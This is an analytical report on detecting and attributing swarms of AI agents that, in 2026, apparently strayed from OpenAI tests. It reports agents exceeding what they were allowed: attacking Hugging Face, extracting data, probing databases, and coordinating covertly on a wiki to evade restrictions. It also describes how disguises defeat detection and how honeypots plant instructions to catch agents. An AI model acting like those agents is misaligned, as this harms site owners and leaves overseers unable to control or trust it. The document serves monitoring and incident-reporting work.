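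There is little evidence that an earlier explanation of DseWiki would have prevented the July attack. If outsiders had recognised the wiki's message board in the week of 16 June, the public would have known, about three weeks before Hugging Face became a target, that agents were pooling answers and evading restrictions. But people at OpenAI seem to have found the wiki by 21 June, and the attack went ahead anyway. The researchers also believe that the two swarms were distinct, so shutting down one would not have stopped the other. At most, the evidence suggests that public pressure might have led OpenAI to look harder at its other tests.

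### Why these cases give no estimate of sensitivity

A simple rule could have raised an alarm on two of the four known swarms, or on three if it used a narrow count for urlquery. These rates of 50 and 75 per cent apply only to swarms that somebody found. The sensitivity of public counts to all swarms is unknown, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. If another 20 did in 2026, three detections out of 24 would be a sensitivity of one in eight.

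The known swarms were unusually easy to find afterwards. Three of them left text on sites that keep their history, and the agents often gave themselves names and wrote to one another in plain language. A swarm would have left much less behind if it had only read pages, or if it had posted on sites that delete old messages. An operator who wanted to hide a swarm would try to limit it to those two activities.

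Later searches have probably made the sample more lopsided. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites after the DseWiki report, and Nolan puts the number at 12 or more within five days. People who search for agents resembling the known ones will mostly find more of the same kind, in this case agents from one company doing web-lookup tasks.

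Public counts would not have revealed at least one known case. Steptoe recounts that during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, separate runs of agents, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public GitHub repository into a shared message board. A handful of extra entries would have made no visible difference to GitHub's totals. The public learned of the case from the institute's own incident report.

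The count of four swarms may be too high. Cable and colleagues link some of the urlquery scans to the DseWiki swarm, and the June uploads to RubyGems targeted many of the same files. If one group of agents was responsible for all three, the public record of 2026 contains two large swarms, one of which appears in three places.

Epidemiologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many cases everybody missed. Suppose one search finds 10 swarms, a separate search finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second search found 4 of the first search's 10, so it probably finds about 40 per cent of all swarms. Since it found 8, the estimated total is 8 / 0.4, or 20. The method requires the two searches to be independent, but the volunteers searching in September 2026 shared leads and looked for the same signs. Their lists would therefore overlap too much, which would make the estimated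 total too low.

Hindsight makes these alarm tests look better than they should, as it does with the later analyses of Milwaukee's outbreak. In May, a watcher would have had to choose to follow an obscure wiki with two edits a year, and then take its alarm seriously among all the others.

The false alarms are easier to measure than the misses. Copies of many of the year's uploads and wiki edits still exist, so a researcher could run the same rules over thousands of series with no reported swarm, then check the uploads or edits behind each alarm. Most alarms would come from spam or a busy weekend, but a few might come from undiscovered swarms.

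## After an alarm, can outsiders tell that AI agents caused it?

In 2026, outsiders could usually show that AI agents had caused a surge once they read what the agents left behind. It was harder to tell whose agents they were, and investigators relied mainly on labels the agents had put on their own work and on OpenAI's later admissions. Both are less dependable than a laboratory test, because an agent can leave out the label and a company can stay silent.

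### The evidence investigators used

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of evidence answers the two questions.

| Evidence | Were they AI agents? | Whose were they? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and labels | Weak | Fairly strong in bulk | Anyone can type them |
| AI-text classifier | Weak to moderate | No help | People also publish AI-written text |
| Messages between agents | Strong | Strong only if they mention the company | Many agents write none |
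| Network addresses | Weak | Strong if the developer owns the range | Platforms rarely publish them |
| Shared tasks and targets | Strong | Strong | Needs a case that is already solved |
| Matching start and stop dates | Weak | Moderate | Coincidence |
| Developer's admission | Very strong | Very strong | The developer decides whether to make it |

Hundreds of the packages on RubyGems had "oai" in their names. Kitts and colleagues found that fifteen gave "oai" as the author and one listed a Gmail contact address beginning with "openai". Some names end in what appear to be Unix timestamps, which count seconds since 1970. Five of these, each named after a different version-control system, have times within 33 seconds of each other on 12 May. The timing suggests automation, but that could have been an ordinary script rather than AI agents.

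"OAI" also stands for the Open Archives Initiative, whose protocol lets libraries share catalogue records, so a maintainer had no particular reason to think of OpenAI in May. It seems unlikely that a human attacker used the label to frame the company, because someone planting false evidence would want people to notice it, and nobody publicly connected the names with OpenAI for four months.

Kitts and colleagues also ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them 100 per cent AI-generated. They treat this as evidence of an agent swarm, though not of OpenAI's involvement. It is weak evidence even of a swarm, because a person can ask a chatbot for malicious code and upload it with a script. Still, the packages were public, so anyone could have run this check in May, when Edwards thought an experienced Ruby programmer had written the code.

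Network addresses would be better evidence if they came from a range that a developer uses only for its agents. An address at a large cloud host only narrows the search to that host's customers. A request sent through a service like urlquery reaches its target from urlquery's address, not the agent's. The OpenAI-linked addresses in DseWiki's visitor log show only that someone using them visited the wiki, not who wrote the posts.

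Shared targets were the best way to connect one site with another. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a 48-hour study by the company Asymmetric Security that used only public data, includes a good example. On 21 June an agent calling itself ResearchHelperY asked on DseWiki for the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's exact prescription figures for parts of Victoria. Scan reports on urlquery, a security scanner, show a program extracting prescription data from a pre-production copy of the institute's website. This suggests a connection because hardly anyone would use a security scanner to fetch Australian health statistics, even though many people want them.

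Matching end dates are weaker evidence. If two unrelated bursts of activity each ended at random within the same two months, they would end on the same day about one time in 60. The joint collapse on 22 June is therefore suggestive, but less so if investigators compared many sites and reported only the matches.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine such evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(trace | agents) / P(trace | another cause)

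Suppose agents cause one in 20 unexplained surges, so the odds that they caused a given surge are 1 to 19. If a classifier flags all agent-made packages and half of those in ordinary spam campaigns, a positive result doubles the odds and raises the probability from 5 to about 10 per cent. The packages might also request the same obscure files as a swarm that investigators have already identified. If half of agent surges would match but only one in 1,000 other surges would, a match raises the odds another 500-fold and the probability to 98 per cent.

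These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the RubyGems investigators gained from being able to compare their case with the DseWiki swarm. The multiplication is valid only if the traces are independent. An "oai" in a package's name and another in its author field probably come from the same habit, so they should count as one trace.

### How volunteers found more sites

Within hours of the DseWiki report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. According to Axios, he had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents used and the phrases they repeated. Kitts and colleagues credit him as the first to discover that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord chat group that soon found likely agent activity on at least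 14 websites.

When Axios reported these finds, most consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the material had no independent confirmation. On most of the new sites, volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell who was running them. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, but the researchers who had reported on that wiki added ten previously undisclosed sites to their own account.

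While Cable and colleagues worked through urlquery's log, Asymmetric Security looked for the same targets in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, and found requests dating back to 23 April. It also re-examined an attempt, first reported by Transluce, to make a US Department of Education database return more rows than it should. The archive showed the attempt but not whether it succeeded. Majid and colleagues investigated activity that others had already attributed to OpenAI's agents, so their findings add to the activity under that attribution but don't independently test it.

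This resembles contact tracing, in which health workers start with a diagnosed patient and look for the people that patient met. It can find cases too small to show up in any count, such as a handful of posts on one site. But it needs a first case, and it finds only sites connected to that case.

Searching for known traces also became less reliable once they were public. From September, anyone could imitate the agents' names and phrases as a joke, and an AI agent told to find more examples could easily return lookalikes. Traces that a platform timestamped before the report are much better evidence. Someone faking the RubyGems packages in May would have needed to know which files the wiki's agents would look for.

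### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract and study attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes one built to detect AI agents among the many automated attackers of badly secured servers. Reworr and Volkov placed decoy servers at ten internet addresses in various countries and hid instructions in the login message and in the output of common commands. One instruction described a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A language model might answer, whereas an ordinary attack script would ignore the instruction.

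A person could also answer the instruction, so the researchers measured response times too. Their own test agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the instruction and type a reply. Most ordinary bots were equally fast, so a quick response could rule out a person but not a scripted bot.

The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months. Eight of these, about one in a million, came from possible AI agents. One of the eight sessions had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it may well have been a person who followed the instruction.

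This early result, from January 2025, doesn't show how common such agents are now. Even then, eight could have been an undercount, because an agent that ignored the planted instruction would have looked like a script, and one that reasoned at length before each command would have looked like a person. Models that better resist planted instructions would be harder to catch this way.

The method is still the closest here to a laboratory test, because it checks whether the visitor understands language. A decoy also has no ordinary users to cause false alarms. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a forum post, proposes offering services that a runaway agent would want but a business would not, such as cloud computing with few identity checks. Some decoys would be obvious and others subtle, so which ones attracted visits would indicate how capable the agents were. According to the post,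 a superintelligent system would probably recognise the traps. Commenters add that public discussion of honeypots may end up in future models' training data.

Those decoys would probably have missed the agents that strayed in 2026, which were looking for statistics. A little-used public wiki with a planted question would have been a better decoy for them.

### Fingerprinting agents by how they browse

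A website's owner can record far more about a visit than a public log shows. When a browser sets up an encrypted connection, its first message lists technical settings that make up its TLS fingerprint. A script on the page can also read details such as screen size and installed fonts, and record typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six AI web agents visit test sites protected by various anti-bot tools. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both using the model Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence. The researchers could still tell all six agents apart from people and from each other by combining network and browser data. Settings meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. For example, one agent reported an old browser version in one place and its real version in another.

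*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nearly identical network traces, and a classifier using TLS data alone never identified Google's correctly. Mouse and keyboard data separated these agents perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that their agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers moved continuously across the page.

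In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assumed that a website's visitor was an agent and asked which model was running it. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, and recorded what each model did and how long it paused.

The table shows each study's best results and how far they fell under harder conditions. F1 combines missed cases and wrong identifications in one score, where 1 is perfect.

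| Study | Size | Best result | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents; 1,383 visits, including people and other bots | 99.3% accuracy | 80.6% without browser data; 45.4% from TLS alone |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 runs each | 100% accuracy | 82% from web request headers alone; 77% from TLS alone |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each; 56 students | F1 above 0.99 | F1 of 0.63 from behaviour on an unfamiliar task |
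| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, 1,050 tasks each | F1 up to 0.96 | Near chance when different software ran the model |

Outsiders do not have these data, and even a platform's owner cannot always collect them. For example, programmers normally upload packages to a registry with a command-line tool, so the registry has no mouse movements to examine.

### Why laboratory accuracy falls in real use

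Most of these classifiers choose from a list of agents they were trained on, so they have to assign a new agent one of the old names. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could instead recognise a model as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.60 for most models, which is only modestly better than guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was unfamiliar, the score was as low as 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

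The software that runs a model affects detection as much as the model does. A classifier trained on models running in one program did little better than chance when the same models ran in another, although training on both programs restored F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. This is a serious problem for detecting agents that stray from a developer's own training or testing, because both the model and the software may be internal, and outsiders would then have no sample sessions to train on.

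Classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained theirs on shopping and forum tasks and tested it on flight booking, F1 fell from almost 1 to 0.63. Adding browser data raised it to 0.97, but some of that recovery probably came from recognising the experiment's computers, since the browser data largely reflected the machines the agents ran on. All the people in Kang and colleagues' study also used a researcher's laptop, so the network data for "humans" mainly describe one computer.

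Even if the agents and tasks were familiar, the rarity of agents would make false alarms a problem. Wang and colleagues' test set contained about 109 human sessions, and their best classifier mistook none of them for an agent. That result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If one session in 1,000 came from an agent, a classifier with that error rate would flag about 27 human sessions for every agent session. Showing that the true rate is lower would take a much larger human sample than the study's 56 students.

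Fayolle and colleagues ran the one test on uninvited visitors. They left their sites open to the public for four months, from January to May 2026, and applied their classifier to the visits they received. They found no clear match with the agents they had studied. Most visits came from search engines, AI companies' crawlers, simple scrapers and security scanners.

That is weak evidence that such agents were rare. The sites displayed clocks at a randomly chosen web address, so few agents would have had reason to visit. Most visitors also did not run the script that collects browser data, and the classifier had been much less accurate without that data. An agent unlike the six studied could also have visited without producing a match.

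### Attribution without the labels

If the agents had never written "oai", investigators could still have connected most of the 2026 cases, because the June packages on RubyGems requested many of the same files as the agents on DseWiki. The messages on DseWiki also read like AI agents comparing answers. Investigators would therefore still have concluded that these were AI agents, and probably related groups of them. Without readable messages, that conclusion would have been much less certain, as it still is for the earliest urlquery scans.

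Public evidence for OpenAI's role would have been much thinner. Only the addresses in DseWiki's visitor log and any hints about the developer in the agents' messages would have remained. That might have been enough to ask the company about the wiki, but hardly enough to publicly accuse it with confidence over RubyGems. For most of the sites Swarmchasers found, the public evidence was already this thin in September.

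Some traces will probably last, because agents that stray during a task usually have no motive to hide, and disguises are hard to get right. Kang and colleagues argue that the TLS fingerprint would be the hardest layer to fake, because an operator would have to alter the browser's underlying software. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays to hide the models' timing, which sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal sessions. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, and it then relied more on what the agents clicked than on when.

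But retraining requires labelled sessions from the disguised agent, and outsiders would have none from a covert swarm. Some disguises are also easy to buy. Two of the cloud-based agents in Fayolle and colleagues' study each connected through more than 30 networks, and an address-checking service classed only 1 or 2 per cent of their addresses as data centres. Wang and colleagues expect agents to type and move the mouse more like humans in future. Public records can also disappear. Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible.

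Labels such as "oai" in package names will probably be the first clue to disappear. A developer embarrassed by finding the label in hundreds of names could train its agents not to use it, or block such names automatically, without making the agents any less likely to stray. AI-text classifiers will also become less useful as more lawful packages and wiki edits come from AI, even if the classifiers remain accurate.

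Shared targets should remain useful as evidence the longest, because an agent sent to find a particular statistic has to request it from somewhere. But an operator trying to hide a swarm could give each agent a different target, or have it request many irrelevant pages as cover. Outsiders might then be able to show that the activity was automated, but not that AI agents caused it.

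## Who could run such a watch, and what should follow an alarm?

No organisation keeps a standing watch for agent swarms across the public internet. Volunteers did much of the searching in September 2026, after the first case became public. The table compares the bodies that could do all or part of this job.

| Option | Data it would hold | Incentives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observatory on public data | Public counts and the items behind them | Gains attention by finding swarms, so may overclaim | Volunteers only |
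| AI Influence Observatory, backed by the UN | Anonymised signals from platforms and developers | Members decide what to send | A proposal |
| Pooled reports from platforms | Sign-ups, network addresses and exact times | Each platform risks looking insecure | No general scheme |
| SAFE, an industry exchange | Confidential incident reports | No legal protection for companies that own up | Draft published in August 2026 |
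| California law | Short reports from AI developers | Developers have reason to report the minimum | In force |
| New York law | Much the same | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU law | Developers' reports of serious incidents | The same | In force |

### Why the job belongs to nobody

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), sorts deployments of agents by who can set rules for them. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect and stop them all. When several companies' agents interact under agreed rules, as in a marketplace, each company controls only its own. The open internet has no central authority, and agents there can cause failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach". Reid and colleagues add that voluntary coalitions cannot close some of these gaps either.

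During the swarms of 2026, RubyGems could see its packages, the moderator of DseWiki could see the posts, and urlquery could see the scans. None of them had a reason to look at the others' data, or a duty to tell anyone about their own.

### Observatories and industry schemes

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory to fill part of this gap. It would combine anonymised signs of coordination from platforms and AI developers with reports from civil-society labs. It would issue rapid warnings, ranked by confidence in the source and likely harm to civic life, and keep an open database of verified cases. Its board would include national delegates, independent technologists, data engineers and civil-society watchdogs.

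The observatory is meant for influence campaigns, so it would need a wider remit to cover package registries and small wikis. It would also depend on what platforms and developers chose to send. National delegates are also a problem, because some governments run influence campaigns themselves and would have reason to delay warnings about them.

A small group at a university or charity could avoid both problems by using only public data. New York's health department ran its symptom monitoring for about $150,000 a year, and a watch on public web data might cost a similar amount. The group would still have an incentive to find swarms, since finding nothing does not attract funding. It should publish its false alarms along with its discoveries.

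Platforms hold better data than any outsider. If RubyGems and urlquery had compared the network addresses behind their surges, they might have found a common source without publishing anyone's address. But a platform that reports a surge may look badly defended, and many registries and wikis have few staff to spare.

AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have already agreed to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, so it probably wouldn't cover thousands of stray edits on an old wiki. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) calls the details of the agreement's use unclear.

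The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would cover more. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it on 4 August as a draft for comment, modelled on the confidential system through which American pilots report mishaps to NASA. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists what members would have to report:

- an AI system accessing or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation
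- a breach of confidential information
- an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission
- certain near misses.

Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and they would describe their fixes within 90 days. They would also have to keep the agents' prompts, tool calls and credentials, which outsiders lack when they try to attribute a surge.

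The draft applies even to incidents that no one intended, so it would cover agents that stray. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. DseWiki is harder to classify because anyone may edit a public wiki, so it is unclear what "without authorisation" means there.

SAFE's main weakness is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance behind it as of August, when it had more than 120 members, including Cloudflare (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. That month, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

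SAFE also doesn't legally protect companies that report their own mistakes. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which is a major reason they report.

### What the law makes developers report

California's law, SB 53, gives the developer of a frontier model 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*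 (2026).

The reporting deadlines matter less than the definition of a reportable incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

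The reporting law can't replace a public watch, because it misses both the attack on Hugging Face and the DseWiki case. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the Hugging Face attack was arguably not reportable. Mission Local reports that a California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", and adds that the law did not cover the DseWiki case either.

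OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the European Commission's draft guidance assumes one system failing once. On DseWiki, many agents made thousands of edits, and hardly any of those edits would have looked serious on its own.

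GovAI recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Arnold and Llerena would keep costs down by allowing periodic reports for less urgent cases. These changes would help outsiders only if regulators shared some of the information. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals.

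### The developer's logs and the public's data

The great advantage of mandatory disclosure is that the developer already has the records. It can search its logs for every site its agents contacted, without needing a baseline or a threshold. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). By then, volunteers had spent weeks searching, and an early tally of their finds came to 14 websites. Public counts would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face.

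However, a developer with complete logs may fail to read them in time. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

Outsiders need no one's permission to use public data, as the RubyGems investigation showed, so they don't have to accept a company's limits on their work. By contrast, when OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

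Public data also cover hidden operators and replicators, which no developer will report. For agents that stray, disclosure is the better source, and public data can be used to check it. The two would be more useful together, because disclosed cases would finally let a watcher measure sensitivity. If developers disclosed 30 swarms with dates and affected sites, the watcher could count how many had set off an alarm.

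The two lists would also give a better capture–recapture estimate than the volunteers' lists do, because they would be more independent of each other. If developers disclosed 30 swarms, the watch found 12, and 6 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, with 24 on neither list. That would probably still be too low, because conspicuous swarms are more likely to appear on both lists. This method wouldn't work with California's anonymised totals, because matching cases requires dates and places.

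### A test of public incident counts

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas of AI where researchers can compare public reports with compulsory ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the monthly count of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The database is crowdsourced and built mainly on press reports, while companies testing self-driving cars must report collisions to the DMV within ten days.

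The comparison covered 85 months, according to the paper, although its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it to at most 0.199.

Abraham and colleagues then used the level and trend of each series to put every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

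κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

That is close to no agreement, though the data limited how high kappa could be. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the DMV series never entered. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, and matching in all 39 would have given a kappa of only about 0.4.

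People did better by reading the reports behind the counts. Using their knowledge of the industry and leaving out the DMV's data, the researchers identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in California by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They think two of these match important shifts in the official record.

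The match is loose, because the nearest breaks their software found in the DMV series were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months earlier. The readers had also analysed the official data, so the test was not blind. The result still supports paying people to read the material behind an alarm.

The study gives more reason to distrust charts of AI incidents in the news than counts of uploads, which do not depend on journalists. A rise in reported swarms after September 2026 could mean that more people were looking or that more agents were running. California can divide collisions by miles driven, but no comparable figure exists for agents. A reporting law could create one by requiring developers to publish the total hours their agents ran with internet access.

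### Machine-written incident records

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise it. The monitor has at least two entries on DseWiki, where the agents' first successful edit was on 24 May 2026. The summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the takeover to spring 2024, and the one in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates its start to May 2023.

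Anyone who relied on these dates would plot one case as two incidents, both in the wrong year. That would ruin a test of lead time, because a real alarm in May 2026 would seem to have come two or three years late. Two entries are too few to estimate the monitor's overall error rate, but they show why a watch that uses AI to summarise its cases should store the dates separately, copied from the platform's own timestamps, and have a person merge duplicates.

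### A graded response

Most alarms will be false, so the first response should be cheap and private. Each later step should require better evidence.

| Step | When to take it | What to do | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | After every alarm | Save copies of the new items and read a sample | About five minutes |
| Ask the platform | The items look automated and nothing public explains them | Send a private note with times and examples | A maintainer's time |
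| Ask developers | The items look like the work of AI agents | Send every large developer the same question, with a deadline | Staff time at each company |
| Publish | Two independent traces point to agents, or a deadline has passed and the activity continues | Release the evidence, the doubts and any replies | False accusations |

Under the earlier assumptions of 10,000 series, a loose threshold and a quick look at each alarm, the watch would send platforms about 44 cases a year, of which only seven would be real. A platform that receives a note from the watch should therefore check its private records before shutting anything down.

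When RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days in May, no newcomer could open an account. Most of the closure came after the uploads had stopped, although it may have kept the agents from returning sooner. RubyGems was responding to a real surge, but false alarms could lead to closures too. If 10,000 sites each closed sign-ups for four days after every false alarm at the loose threshold, about 40 of them would have sign-ups closed at any given time. At the strict threshold, the closures would total about 15 days a year across all the sites.

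A registry could take milder measures, such as limiting how many packages a new account may publish in a day or holding packages from new accounts for review during a surge. Someone publishing a first package would hardly notice the limit, but a swarm would need many more accounts.

The watcher should ask every large developer the same question, because the evidence may not show whose agents were involved. A list of exact times and package names would let each company search its logs. A denial should not end the inquiry, since OpenAI may have been unable to find the RubyGems attack in its own records. The watcher should save copies of the evidence before asking, in case the platform or the developer deletes any of it.

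SAFE's deadlines of four business days for a first reply and 30 days before publication would suit this process. An alarm on RubyGems on 12 May could then have led to a public account by late June instead of 11 September, if somebody had recognised the packages as agents' work.

People who notice something odd also need somewhere to report it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers who find AI flaws tell no one, or tell only one developer when several are affected. They propose legal protection for researchers acting in good faith and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass a standard report to everyone concerned. The moderator of DseWiki could have reported to such a center in June.

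State regulators are a partial substitute. California must accept reports from the public, and so must New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But California's office has to review only the developers' reports and may ignore the public's. The form also requires an explanation of why the incident qualifies, which outsiders can seldom give.

### Privacy and ordinary users

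A small enough total can reveal a person. On a wiki with two edits a year, a count of one and the page history together identify one editor. DseWiki even publishes its visitors' network addresses.

Statistical agencies often withhold counts below five or ten for this reason. A swarm watch would need those counts for its own analysis, because two or three edits may be the whole signal on a quiet wiki. It could keep them private and publish only the alarms that are confirmed by a check. It should also delete visitors' addresses after an investigation, while keeping daily totals and public packages for later searches.

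Platforms could safely release more detailed series, such as sign-ups by network range, if they added random noise to each count. When one person can change a count by at most one, a standard choice is noise with an SD of about 1.4, which limits what anyone can learn about that person. This noise would raise the SD of a series from 10 to only √(10² + 1.4²), or about 10.1, but on a wiki with almost no activity it would hide most of what the watcher is looking for.

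Mistaking people for agents could do more harm than leaking a count. Schroeder and colleagues expect this to happen to genuine users, and expect some people to deliberately accuse opponents of being agents to discredit them. A human crowd can closely resemble a swarm. If 200 students on a programming course publish their first packages on the same afternoon, the registry gets a burst of new accounts with nearly identical code. A campaign group that asks its supporters to comment on a government proposal produces a similar burst, and falsely labelling it a swarm could keep real people from being heard.

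Testing individual visitors risks harming legitimate users. Classifiers that look for human mouse movements may well misjudge people who navigate by keyboard or with assistive software. Proof-of-identity checks would exclude some users because, as Schroeder and colleagues note, millions of people have no formal identity documents. A watch should therefore publish the series, the dates and samples of the content, but leave out account names unless the accounts are clearly automated.

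Lawful automation needs different treatment, because the watcher may correctly attribute a surge to agents but mistakenly call it covert. For example, a maintainer might openly use an agent to publish fixes to fifty packages in one evening. Registries could offer a voluntary label for such uploads, like the flag on Wikipedia's approved bots, and the watcher could subtract labelled uploads before running any test. Covert operators could misuse the label, so the watcher should also track labelled uploads as a separate series.
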